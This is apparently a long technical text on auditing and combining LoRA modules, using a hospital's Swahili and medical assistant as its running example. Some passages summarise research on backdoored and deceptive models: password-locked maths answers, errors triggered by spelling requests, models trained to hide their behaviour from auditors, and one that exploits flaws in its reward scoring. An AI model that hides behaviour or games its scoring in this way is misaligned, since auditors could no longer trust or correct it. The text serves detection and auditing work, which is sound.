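The modules' labels are a poor guide to their effects. The mathematics module made the model worse at school mathematics, and the code module didn't make it better at programming. Two of the modules each lowered the GSM8K score by about five points on their own, so interference between modules doesn't explain all of the merged model's drop, which the merged score alone could not have shown.

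Small tests limit what an auditor can conclude. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which gives each score a standard error of almost four points, so the code module's three-point loss could easily be chance. Reducing that error to one point would take around 2,300 problems. GSM8K is large enough to make the five-point losses fairly convincing. The researchers tested the medical module only on school mathematics, so its scores don't show whether it contains any medical knowledge.

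Even a thorough set of tests reveals only the behaviour that its questions bring out. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built models to misbehave in narrow circumstances. Some introduce errors only when a user asks them to fix spelling, and others answer mathematics questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password. An auditor who never asked for a spelling correction would find nothing wrong with the first kind. This is the main reason to look for ways to examine what a module contains.

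### Recovering a module's domain

The simplest question about a module's content is what kind of text it was trained on. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether a program can identify this without seeing the training data. Using Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, Rane trained two LoRA modules on each of 18 public datasets, 36 in total. The datasets covered five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories.

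A simple classifier then received one of three kinds of evidence about each module: statistics computed from the weights, the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs) on 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", or the text the model wrote in reply to those prompts. To prevent the classifier from merely recognising a dataset, Rane always tested it on modules from a dataset absent from the classifier's training. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

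| Evidence | Domain correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 41.7% | 19.4% to 63.9% |
| Activations | 61.1% | 41.7% to 80.6% |
| Generated text | 63.9% | 41.7% to 86.1% |

The intervals are wide because they allow for the similarity between two modules from the same dataset. The interval for the weights includes 20%, so their score may be no better than guessing. Before the experiment, Rane predicted that the weights would reveal the most and the text the least. The scores were in the opposite order, though 36 modules are too few to establish a ranking.

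The weight statistics also depended on how the modules were built. On ten more modules, with rank 8 or 64 instead of 16, the classifier labelled three correctly from the weights and eight from the text. Using the weights, it labelled all five rank-64 modules as medical. A higher rank changes the sizes that the classifier relies on, whatever the training data.

An auditor could use the text-based version without access to the module's file, but the hospital would learn little from it. The five domains are very different from one another, and "non-English text" is one of them, so the classifier cannot label a module as both Swahili and medical. Rane could also match modules to their exact dataset almost perfectly, given another module from the same dataset for comparison. This worked even when the two modules had trained on largely different samples from the dataset. The traces therefore seem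 to reflect the dataset as a whole, and an auditor could not use them to tell whether it included a particular patient's record.

### Reading the weights

Rane's statistics covered the size of the update, its spread across the layers and the relative strength of its parts. They did not cover the directions in which the update acts, which may hold much of the content. An auditor comparing directions first has to account for the many pairs of B and A that produce the same update. For any invertible matrix G, BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so two files can look unrelated but produce the same update.

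Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the update as a sum of r simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

For an input x, part k adds σₖ(vₖ · x)uₖ to the output. The vector vₖ is the input direction the part responds to, uₖ is the direction it pushes the output, and σₖ is the part's strength. If σₖ is 3 and the overlap vₖ · x is 0.5, the part adds 1.5 units along uₖ. The module adds nothing to the output when the input is at right angles to every vₖ, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes for modules that adapt image generators.

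The decomposition gives an auditor a finite list of parts to inspect. A rank-16 module that changes all 224 of the usual matrices in Llama 3.1 8B has at most 3,584 parts, while full retraining of the same matrices could produce about 720,000. Some parts have a recognisable meaning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) shows directions that respond to the word "Wait", to single-letter variables in mathematics, and to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. But the researchers describe these examples as cherry-picked, so the examples do not show that a typical part has a recognisable meaning.

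A part's strength also doesn't show how much it matters. In *Audit Before You Merge*, the mathematics module's update was more than 15 times as large as the general-language module's, yet the two lowered GSM8K scores by about the same amount. Even a strong part has no effect if no input points in its direction, and later layers can amplify a weak part enough to give it a large effect.

Programs can learn to extract some facts from a module's decomposed weights. Han and colleagues trained one on a collection of Llama-3.2-3B modules to predict each module's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On modules it had not seen, its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.99, with an average error of 0.32 points. It did much worse at identifying which emotions the training text expressed, scoring 61 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

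Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *From LoRA to Language*. They used a program that turns each skill document, a set of written instructions for a type of task such as reviewing code, into a LoRA module for Qwen3-8B, and then tried to recover the document from the module. The updates for different skills were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction. After they subtracted what the modules shared, 11.6% of the updates' squared size remained. The program may have caused some of this similarity, but an auditor who looked only at the largest directions would mostly have seen features common to every skill.

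In the remainder, the researchers did find traces of the subject. When they translated each module's output directions into words from the model's vocabulary, 73% of the top 40 words appeared in the module's own document, compared with 11% in other documents. For all 37 test modules, a matching program picked the correct document from 237 candidates. The researchers also tested programs that wrote the document from an encoding of the weights. The best one stated 22.7% of the original's key instructions when given the right module and 22.5% when given the wrong one, so it was producing plausible general advice. Swadha and colleagues estimate that the weights contributed about one bit of information to the text, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

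If the hospital gave an auditor a list of candidate datasets, methods like these might help pick out the right one, but they would be of little use for discovering something in the medical module that nobody had thought to list.

### Comparing activations

An auditor can learn more by running the model on the same text with the module on and then off, and comparing the hidden states. The difference is the module's effect on how the model processes that text. Hidden states are hard to read directly, so researchers often break them down with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the passages where it is most active.

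Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, developed a variant that compares a model with a panel of other developers' models. They train one dictionary on the hidden states of four reference models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. For the model under audit, they fit a linear map D that predicts its hidden states h from the shared features z. They then train a second, smaller dictionary on the part that the prediction misses:

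r = h − Dz

Any feature in the second dictionary describes something that the reference models do not account for.

To test the method, Wu and Che planted three hidden objectives in a Mistral and a Qwen model by merging in a small LoRA module for each objective. One module made the model promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. Another made it argue for epicycles, the small circles ancient astronomers used to explain planetary motion. The third made it slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. In all six paired runs (three random seeds on each model), the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. They did not run these two comparisons on Qwen.

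They also suppressed the six most relevant directions while the models were writing. The share of answers expressing the planted objective fell from 100% to zero, and control answers remained free of it. This is good evidence that the directions were part of the cause, although suppressing them could also make the answers bland.

The test provides less evidence about whether the method can find an objective that nobody suspects. Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were on answers showing the planted objective than on control answers. The auditor therefore needed prompts that brought the objective out, and could have read about Lunaria Mousse in the answers to those prompts. The method located the mechanism behind a known behaviour and provided a way to suppress it.

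The second dictionary can also contain features unrelated to any module. In a Qwen model with no planted objective, it captured a distinctive way of writing about emergency powers and public order. If that model had carried a medical module, an auditor could have wrongly attributed this style to the module. Switching the module off would show whether it was responsible, provided the operator had kept it separate. The shared features capture whatever all the reference models have in common, which would probably include ordinary medical knowledge. That might help an auditor of the hospital's module by leaving mainly what was peculiar to the hospital's records in the second dictionary, but Wu and Che did not test a domain module.

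### Training a model to describe a module

Another approach is to ask the adapted model what it has learned. Models usually answer such questions badly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a LoRA module to help. With this module added, a model can answer questions about how further training changed it. Shenoy and colleagues extended the idea to larger models and more varied behaviour, and call the result an *introspection adapter*.

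They first created hundreds of versions of one base model, mostly by training a LoRA module Δᵢ to produce a known behaviour bᵢ, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single further module, A, on all of these versions together. With Δᵢ frozen, A learned to make the combined model state bᵢ when asked about unusual habits:

base + Δᵢ + A → description of bᵢ

A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. After this training, an auditor can add A to a new version of the same base model and ask it the same questions.

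Shenoy and colleagues tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses at its behaviour. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In a separate experiment on behaviours similar to those in training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave correct descriptions 38% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter model 77%.

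The adapter was less successful with a model whose many habits served one purpose. Training had taught that model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers. Over 100 questions, its responses disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without the adapter, but never the aim behind them. In a test on models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests, the adapter revealed that most had stopped refusing such requests, but it did not reveal the encryption. An auditor of the hospital's module might likewise get a correct but partial account and have no way of knowing what was missing.

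More seriously, the adapter often attributes behaviour from its own training to models that don't have it. In one comparison, 33% of answers from two models that hid their abilities described this behaviour, but so did 16% of answers from models that did not. An auditor should therefore test each description by switching the module on and off.

Swadha and colleagues also did much better when they ran the module on its base. They trained a small writer on top of the adapted model, and it recovered 43.7% of a document's key instructions, compared with 1.3% when they attached the wrong module. This worked for modules whose training had stored the document's text. When training had used only answers shaped by the document, which they consider more common, the writers recovered 1% to 2%. Even in the successful case, 39% of the instructions in the recovered documents had no support in the original.

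For modules of the harder kind, an AI agent ran the model with and without the module and wrote instructions based on the differences. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the instructions reproduced 58% to 71% of the module's benefit. But where the right behaviour was easy to guess, an agent that improved its instructions by trial and error, without the module, did equally well. Good medical advice in an agent's instructions would therefore be weak evidence about what the hospital's module contains.

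These methods identify general habits, subjects or short sets of instructions. None has recovered the contents of tens of thousands of patient records from a module. The hospital probably cares most about whether the module can reproduce a particular patient's details. To test this, the auditor would have to prompt the model for those details directly, and a failure to produce them would not prove that they were absent.

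### Why the base model has to be part of the inspection

A small module is easier to inspect in some respects. Switching it off restores the base model exactly, which gives a clean comparison, and its update has few enough directions to list. But the update's effect still depends on the base model, which supplies the hidden states it acts on and processes the result in later layers. If one base uses a certain direction to represent drug doses and another uses it for something unrelated, the same update will respond to different things in each. The wrong-base module's update was the same size on Llama 3.1 as on Llama 3, but its directions no longer fitted the surrounding weights.

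Much of the knowledge a module appears to add may already be in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues reduced their introspection adapter on a 14-billion-parameter model to rank 1 in a single layer, and it still achieved 69% of the full version's performance. They conclude that the adapter mostly brings out an ability the base model already had. A medical module could work the same way, by making the model use medical knowledge it learned in pretraining, in which case an auditor would not find that knowledge in the module's weights.

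A description from an introspection adapter can also refer to the base model, even when the auditor asked about the module. When Shenoy and colleagues put a hidden behaviour into a model after training the adapter, the model described the behaviour in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the behaviour had been in the base from the start, the rate was still 8% to 10%.

An inspection report should identify both the module and the exact base weights, preferably by hash, and the auditor should repeat the tests if either changes. Switching on the Swahili module in effect changes the base that the medical module acts on, so results from testing the medical module alone may not hold for the assistant that the hospital's patients use.

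## Combining a language module with a domain module

When a patient asks the hospital's assistant in Swahili about a prescription, the answer has to draw on both modules. The engineers can stack the modules, so that one processes the other's output, or add their updates together. They can also give each module its own layers, or use a router to choose and weight modules for each question. Any of these systems can log which modules were switched on. Working out how each module affected the answer is harder, to a degree that depends on the method.

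### Stacking

As in MAD-X, the language adapter comes first in the stack, and here a domain adapter takes the task adapter's place. Cooper Stickland, Bérard and Nikoulina (2021), in *Multilingual Domain Adaptation for NMT*, built such stacks for machine translation. Leaving out a normalisation step, the two adapters in a layer compute

z = h + L(h)

output = z + D(z)

where h is the hidden state, L(h) is what the language adapter adds, and D(z) is what the domain adapter adds. An observer who records the hidden states can read off both additions exactly. But z already contains L(h), so D(z) depends on the language adapter too. With the language adapter off, the domain adapter would add D(h), which may be quite different. The observer can therefore tell which adapter made each change, but not whether it would have made the same change alone.

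The translation model was small by current standards, but the experiment closely resembles the hospital's problem, because the researchers left some combinations of language and domain out of the training:

1. They trained a translation model on 803 million pairs of web sentences, covering English and 11 other European languages.
2. They froze the model and trained a language adapter for each of the 12 languages, again on web text.
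3. They froze the language adapters as well, and trained a medical adapter on documents from the European Medicines Agency in English, French, German and Czech.
4. They tested medical translation among 11 languages, including seven that the medical adapter had never seen.

A model of this kind has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The medical adapter can go in either part or in both. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The columns show which of the two languages appeared in the medical training.

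| System | Both languages | Target only | Source only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language adapters, no medical adapter | 29.6 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Medical adapter in both parts | 44.0 | 36.7 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| Medical adapter in encoder | 42.6 | 34.0 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
| Medical adapter in decoder | 41.7 | 40.7 | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| Medical adapter in decoder, plus back-translation | 40.9 | 38.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
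| All weights retrained on medical text in every language | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.2 | 44.2 |

With the medical adapter in both the encoder and the decoder, scores rose by about 14 points when the adapter's training had covered both languages. When the model had to write in a language absent from that training, scores fell about ten points below those of the system with no medical adapter. Only 71% to 76% of these translations were in the requested language, and the rest were often in English, copied from the source, or a mixture. Cooper Stickland and colleagues think this happened partly because the decoder's medical adapter had been trained on output in only four languages, so it learned to produce those languages along with medical vocabulary. A medical module trained on English records could similarly cause a model to use English in answers that should be in Swahili.

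The researchers randomly skipped the medical adapter during training so that the adapters would rely on each other less. This raised the share of output in the right language to 82%, but the scores stayed well below 30. Back-translation helped much more. The researchers used the model to translate medical text in the missing languages into English, then trained on the resulting pairs. This requires medical text in the missing language, and the hospital has none in Swahili.

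One variant shows why the engineers should freeze the Swahili module before they train the medical one. When the researchers let the language adapters keep changing during medical training, scores among the four training languages rose to 45.8, but translation into the other languages scored 0.0 BLEU, with at most 2% of the output in the right language. The medical adapter had probably adjusted to the altered language adapters and no longer worked with the others.

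Translation is a demanding test because the model has to write in the right language. Question answering avoids that difficulty if the model only has to mark the answer in a passage. In *M2QA*, Engländer, Sterz and colleagues (2024) collected 13,500 questions of this kind, 1,500 for each combination of three languages (German, Turkish and Chinese) and three domains (product reviews, news and creative writing). Two-fifths of the questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should report that.

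The researchers extended MAD-X by placing a domain adapter between the language adapter and the task adapter. In the first version, MAD-X+Domain, they trained the domain adapters only on English text and the task adapter on questions about English Wikipedia. To answer questions about Turkish news, they replaced the English language adapter with the Turkish one and the Wikipedia domain adapter with the news one, a pairing that had never occurred in training. In the second version, MAD-X², they trained the language and domain adapters together on text from every combination of language and domain except Turkish and Chinese creative writing. The table compares the F1 scores of both versions with those of XLM-R Base, retrained in full on the same English questions.

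| System | German, answerable | German, unanswerable | German, all | Turkish, answerable | Turkish, unanswerable | Turkish, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained XLM-R | 35.7 | 59.9 | 45.4 | 32.4 | 61.7 | 44.1 |
| MAD-X+Domain | 22.2 | 74.5 | 43.2 | 14.8 | 84.2 | 42.6 |
| MAD-X² | 28.2 | 69.4 | 44.7 | 11.4 | 91.3 | 43.3 |

The stacks' overall scores were close to the retrained model's, but the stacks found far fewer answers. They made up the difference by reporting more often that there was no answer. A program that always reported no answer would score 40 overall.

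Missing training text does not fully explain the weakness. MAD-X² scored 4.0 on answerable questions about Turkish creative writing, which it had never trained on, compared with 22.7 for the retrained model. But it scored only about 8 on Turkish product reviews, which were in its training text. The Chinese scores were misleading because the usual scoring program separates words at spaces, and the Chinese reviews and stories have none, so it treated a whole passage as one word. With a proper word splitter, both stacks still scored below 5 on answerable questions in those two domains.

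### Addition

LoRA modules need no order, because the engineers can add both updates to the same base weights:

W = W₀ + ΔW_Swahili + ΔW_medical

They have to add the products BA, not the thin matrices themselves. Suppose the modules have the same rank and scaling factor, and write L for the language module and D for the domain module. Adding the thin matrices first gives

(B_L + B_D)(A_L + A_D) = B_L A_L + B_D A_D + B_L A_D + B_D A_L

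The last two terms combine half of one module with half of the other. Neither module contained them, and testing either module alone would not have revealed their effect.

While the files stay separate, an observer can compute the term each module adds at every weight matrix, although each term depends on an input that both modules have already changed. After merging, subtracting the original base weights from the merged weights gives only the sum ΔW_Swahili + ΔW_medical, which countless pairs of updates could produce. Recovering either update requires a saved copy of the other.

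Adding a language module's update to a domain module's does not guarantee that the model can use both abilities together. *One Domain, Many Tongues* (2026) tests an arrangement close to the hospital's. It combines a domain LoRA for interpreting satellite and aerial images with a language LoRA, without any training examples that pair the domain with the language. Only one of the trained systems in the comparison beat the untrained base model on questions that needed both abilities. Its two modules had trained jointly under a constraint that kept their updates orthogonal. The researchers conclude that the abilities do transfer, but are hindered by interference between the modules and poor output-language fidelity (too few answers in the language of the question). Cooper Stickland and colleagues found the same fidelity problem in translation five years earlier. The hospital could therefore have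 two modules that each pass their own tests but together do worse than no modules at all.

### Layer assignment

Engineers can avoid adding two updates to the same matrix by giving each module different layers. Earlier research suggests that the first and last layers of a language model do much of the work of converting between a particular language and a more general internal representation, while the middle layers do more of the reasoning. The language module therefore gets the outer layers and the other module gets the middle ones:

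W = W₀ + ΔW_language (outer layers)

W = W₀ + ΔW_domain (middle layers)

This method is easier to inspect than adding the modules' updates together. Each weight matrix contains at most one module's update, so an auditor who has the base model and the list of layers can separate the modules even after a merge. The modules' effects still mix in the hidden states, because the middle layers receive input that the language module has already changed. The engineers also discard part of each module, so an earlier audit of the complete medical module would not describe the part still in use.

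Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, tested layer assignment on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one expert on English mathematics problems and separate experts on general instructions, without mathematics, in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Each dataset had 80,000 examples. In one arrangement, the language expert supplied the first eight and last four layers, and the mathematics expert supplied the rest. The table gives accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, averaged across the four models and three languages.

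| Training | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| English mathematics only | 18.9% | 19.6% |
| Target language only | 19.7% | 20.3% |
| Both datasets mixed in one run | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Separate experts, combined by layer | 20.8% | 21.5% |

Combining LoRA experts by layer scored on average 1.1 percentage points higher than mixing the data and 1.8 higher than the base model. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so 1.1 points is fewer than three problems. The average covers many runs, and Bandarkar and Peng report that the differences between training methods are statistically significant. But they tried three ways of dividing the layers and generally reported the best, which favours the layer method over data mixing, where there are no layers to divide. In Swahili, the LoRA version rose from 23.5% to 25.8%.

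The mathematics expert is also only a loose proxy for a domain module. School mathematics depends mainly on reasoning and requires few facts. A medical module has to supply drug names, doses and symptoms, which the model then has to express in Swahili. If those facts are not concentrated in the middle layers, discarding the medical module's outer layers would remove some of them.

Layers that can be separated after training may also work better if they are trained together. When Bandarkar and Peng trained only the layers they meant to keep, the LoRA score fell from 20.8% to 20.0%, although they had expected it to rise. On English mathematics, the base models averaged 78.4% and the fully trained experts 80.1%. Resetting the experts' first eight and last four layers to their original values left the average at 79.8%, while resetting the middle layers instead left it at 78.9%, so most of the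 improvement, but not all, depended on the middle layers.

The method assumes that language training mainly affects the outer layers. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) retrained six copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one each for English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Each copy learned from about 500,000 examples with worked reasoning, drawn from the same English collection and translated where necessary. They then compared the six weight updates layer by layer, using cosine similarity. The average similarity was about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22 and low towards both ends of the model.

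A simple calculation shows how much overlap this implies. Suppose each update consists of a part c, common to all six languages, and a part of its own that is at right angles to everything else. If the parts are the same size in every language, the similarity between any two updates is

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖own part‖²)

A value of 0.6 then means that the common part makes up 60% of each update's squared size. Lasbordes and colleagues also found that a single direction accounted for 65% to 74% of the six updates' combined squared size in these layers. The simple model predicts 67%, which fits this result reasonably well.

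The Swahili update is therefore not purely linguistic. In the middle layers, most of it resembles the updates from training in French or Chinese, most likely because all six copies learned the same methods of reasoning from the same solutions. These were full updates, not LoRA modules, and a Swahili module trained on news would probably have less in common with modules for other languages. But any language module learns more from its corpus than the language itself.

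The researchers then replaced layers 13 to 22 of the Swahili model with those of the English model. Its average score on mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming rose from 67.0 to 69.1, and it continued to reason in Swahili. Whatever kept it writing Swahili must therefore have been in the other layers or in the base model. The middle layers were not fully interchangeable. When the researchers put those of the German or Chinese model into the French one, the improvement disappeared. The range of layers that could be replaced without changing the reasoning language also varied. The French model stopped reasoning in French when layers beyond 22 were replaced. In the Chinese model, replacing layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the reasoning switch to English partway through, so the researchers had to stop at layer 20.

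Language training can also change behaviour unrelated to language. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, one language at a time. When the model was asked harmful questions in those languages, a judge model rated an average of 46.0% of its answers unsafe before the training and 53.9% afterwards. They also trained an expert on English safety examples and combined it with the language experts, both by adding the updates and by assigning layers. The table gives the share of Swahili answers that two judge models rated unsafe.

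| Llama 3.1 8B, questions in Swahili | Judge: Gemma 3 | Judge: Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.9% | 14.7% |
| Swahili expert | 58.5% | 17.8% |
| English safety expert | 33.4% | 10.3% |
| Both, by addition | 44.8% | 13.0% |
| Both, by fixed layer assignment | 40.8% | 14.9% |

Both judges rated the Swahili expert less safe than the base model. Both also rated the safety expert alone safer than either combination, so adding Swahili back reduced the safety gain. The judges disagreed about which combination was safer, and their overall rates differed by a factor of about three or four. These results don't show whether the hospital should prefer addition or layer assignment, but with either method it should repeat its safety tests in Swahili after combining the modules.

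### Routing and learned fusion

Stacking, addition and layer assignment apply the same modules to every question until someone changes the settings. A router can change the mixture for each question, or even for each token. For an input x, one weight matrix then computes

W₀x + g₁(x)ΔW₁x + g₂(x)ΔW₂x + …

where each g is the weight given to a module. If every g is 0 or 1, the router simply switches modules on and off. If they take values in between, it blends them, which researchers call fusion.

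A trained router can set the weights. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) describes one that weights LoRA modules at the model's projection matrices, and gives the example of combining a mathematics module with a medical one for questions that need both. When the training data has domain labels, developers can use a fixed rule instead of a trained router while the modules train together. A trained router may also depend on the clinical records, and the hospital would have to document it as it would a module.

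Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, avoid training a router. Their method, LoGo, scores the modules by how strongly each responds to the question:

1. Run the question through the model once, with all the modules attached.
2. In the last layer, measure the size of each module's output for the question's final token, sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢh‖. (A variant measures how concentrated the output is.)
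3. Keep the 20 modules with the highest scores.
4. Give each a weight equal to its score divided by the sum of the 20 scores, and generate the answer with this mixture.

The weights add up to 1, so modules also weaken one another. If only the Swahili and medical modules were available and both scored the same, each would run at half strength. The score also depends on the size of a module's update, so a module with a large update tends to score highly on every question, relevant or not. The public modules described earlier differed in size by a factor of more than 15.

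The researchers tested LoGo with 260 modules on each of three base models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average score on difficult reasoning tasks from 27.3 to 38.3. AdapterSoup, an older method that picks modules by the similarity of their training text and averages them equally, reached 42.5. On programming tasks unlike anything in the modules' training, LoGo scored 14.4, AdapterSoup 12.5 and the base model 3.8. With a DeepSeek model, LoGo was clearly worse than AdapterSoup at answering factual questions, scoring 24.4 to AdapterSoup's 31.1. LoGo is a reasonable method when nobody has examples of the questions to expect, but it isn't reliably better than simpler methods.

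A routed system can log exactly which modules it used and with what weights, but the weights do not reliably show how much each module changed the answer. The choices can also be hard to explain. Given two questions that asked it to sort words alphabetically, LoGo selected modules trained on Wikipedia biographies for both, and for one of them it also selected a module trained on linear equations. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not separate topic, style and skill. If LoGo chose the hospital's medical module, an observer could not tell whether it had responded to the medical content or to the style of clinical writing.

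### Choices for the hospital

If the operator knows that a question is in Swahili and about medicine, a fixed rule can switch on the two modules without a router, and one line in the log is enough to record this. With LoRA modules, the engineers should first try adding the updates at run time without merging them, because this keeps both modules whole and their files separate. If the answers slip into English, the engineers should then try assigning different layers to each module, and test where to set the boundaries on the hospital's own base model. Neither method has a strong enough record to assume that it will work, so the engineers need a test set of medical questions in Swahili, written or checked by people who speak it. They should use it to compare the combination with the base model and with each module alone.

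The engineers also need to decide whether the model must reason in Swahili or only answer in it. Lasbordes and colleagues trained another version of their Swahili model to reason in English and answer in Swahili. It averaged 70.5, compared with 69.1 for the version with English middle layers. The difference was largest on competition mathematics, so it may matter less for questions about prescriptions. But a Swahili-speaking nurse could check the model's reasoning if it were in Swahili.

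When the domain is unknown, the operator can still fix the language module by rule and use a router only for the domain. This prevents the language and domain modules from competing for weight. A patient might be asking about a bill, a medicine or a bus route to the clinic, and the hospital might have modules for only some of these. Holtermann, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *What the Weight?!*, studied this situation with adapters for 21 websites, which they combined to model text from ten others. They compared two ways of combining k chosen modules, where θᵢ stands for module i and wᵢ for its weight:

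Averaging the parameters: f(x; w₁θ₁ + … + w_kθ_k)

Averaging the outputs: w₁f(x; θ₁) + … + w_kf(x; θ_k)

Averaging the outputs, also called ensembling, usually gave better predictions. It is also the easiest method to inspect, because each module produces a complete prediction before the averaging. But it requires running the model once for each module, and it is better suited to modules that are alternatives to each other, such as two medical modules from different clinics. A model with only the Swahili module and a model with only the medical module would each lack something the answer needs, and averaging their predictions would not supply it. The hospital could average across domain modules if the Swahili module were on in every run.

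A simple way to choose the weights is to compare the new text with samples of each module's training domain. Doing this by sentence similarity or shared vocabulary often worked better than methods that used the language model's own uncertainty. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large with all 21 modules, weighted by sentence similarity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

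| Text to predict | No modules | Averaged parameters | Averaged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical site (ncbi.nlm.nih.gov) | 12.6 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Customer reviews (yelp.com) | 23.0 | 23.3 | 23.6 |

The modules helped with biomedical text, perhaps because several were trained on scientific journals. With customer reviews, using every module was slightly worse than using none. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that the number of modules generally matters more than their exact weights. The hospital's router should therefore be able to choose no domain module. The base model with the Swahili module would then answer the question about the bus.

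For the medical module, the samples used to measure similarity could be patient records, which the hospital would have to delete along with the module. LoGo stores no samples, which is an advantage for a hospital that may lose the right to its data. It also adds little delay when there are only a few modules, about 0.005 seconds per module in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Patients may also mix languages, for example by asking in Swahili about a diagnosis copied from an English letter. None of these experiments tested such messages. A router that worked token by token could switch the Swahili module on and off mid-sentence, and the hidden states from the Swahili part would then reach layers set up for English. Leaving the module on for the whole message seems safer, and some indirect evidence supports it. The Swahili model that Lasbordes and colleagues trained scored 72.4 on questions in English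 and 67.0 on the same questions in Swahili, although that training included no English and the model reasoned in Swahili both times. Its Swahili training had evidently not stopped it from understanding English. A smaller module trained on other text might behave differently, so the hospital should test its own.

Mixed messages also complicate the language check. Output-language fidelity compares the answer's language with the question's, but a mixed question has two languages. The operator has to set a rule, such as replying in the language of the patient's own words and leaving drug names as they are. Automatic language identification is least reliable on the short, number-filled text that clinics produce. Cooper Stickland and colleagues excluded sentences whose reference translations their program assigned to the wrong language, so that very short or numerical examples would not distort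 the count. For a message containing only a drug name and a dose, the assistant would do better to use the language of the patient's previous messages.

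## Measuring what each module contributes

The hospital's engineers can measure how much each module improves the assistant's answers by asking it the same questions with neither module on, with each module on alone, and with both on, then comparing the scores. For either module, two of these four configurations show its effect on the base model, and the other two show its effect when the other module is also on.

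### The four-configuration test

The questions should be the kind the assistant was built to answer, which here are medical questions in Swahili. The engineers keep the prompts and settings fixed and change only the modules. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Configuration | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 50% |
| Base and Swahili module | 58% |
| Base and medical module | 62% |
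| Base and both modules | 61% |

Alone, the Swahili module adds 8 points and the medical module adds 12. If the effects simply added up, the two together would score 50 + 8 + 12 = 70. They score 61, so the interaction is −9 points. Writing s for the score,

interaction = s(both) − s(Swahili) − s(medical) + s(base) = 61 − 58 − 62 + 50 = −9

The medical module scores slightly higher alone (62) than with the Swahili module (61). An engineer who skipped the medical-only run would miss this and conclude that each module had helped, because the score rises from 50 with neither module to 58 with the Swahili module and 61 with both.

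Adding gains in percentage points is reasonable in the middle of the scale but fails near the top. If the base scored 90% and adding each module alone raised that to 95% and 96%, the additive prediction for the pair would be 101%, so even a perfect pair would appear to interact badly. Assuming instead that each module multiplies the odds of a correct answer avoids this problem. The odds are 9 to 1 for the base, 19 to 1 with the first module and 24 to 1 with the second, so the prediction for the pair is 19 × 24 / 9, or about 51 to 1, which is 98.1%. In the hospital's example, the same method predicts 69.3%, so the choice of scale hardly matters there.

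Each added module doubles the number of configurations. Testing all of them takes four runs for two modules and 1,024 for ten, so an operator with a large library can test only selected combinations.

### Dividing the credit

The medical module adds 12 points to the base model but only 3 to a model that already has the Swahili module. The Swahili module adds 8 points to the base and takes 1 away when the medical module is already on. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages these figures over every order in which someone could add the modules. For two modules there are two orders:

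medical: (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5

Swahili: (8 − 1) / 2 = 3.5

The two values add up to 11, which is the whole gain from 50 to 61, so no points are left over or counted twice. Because the values are averages, the order no longer matters. This would be useful if the hospital had to divide a payment between two suppliers.

With two modules, each Shapley value equals the module's effect alone plus half the interaction, so here each module's value is 4.5 points lower than its effect alone. The equal split is a convention and doesn't show which module causes the loss when the two are combined.

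A module's average value is a poor guide to whether to delete it. The Swahili module has a value of 3.5, yet deleting it would raise the score from 61 to 62. Deleting the medical module would lower the score by 3 points, less than half its value of 7.5. An operator deciding whether to delete a module should look at the score of the configuration that would remain.

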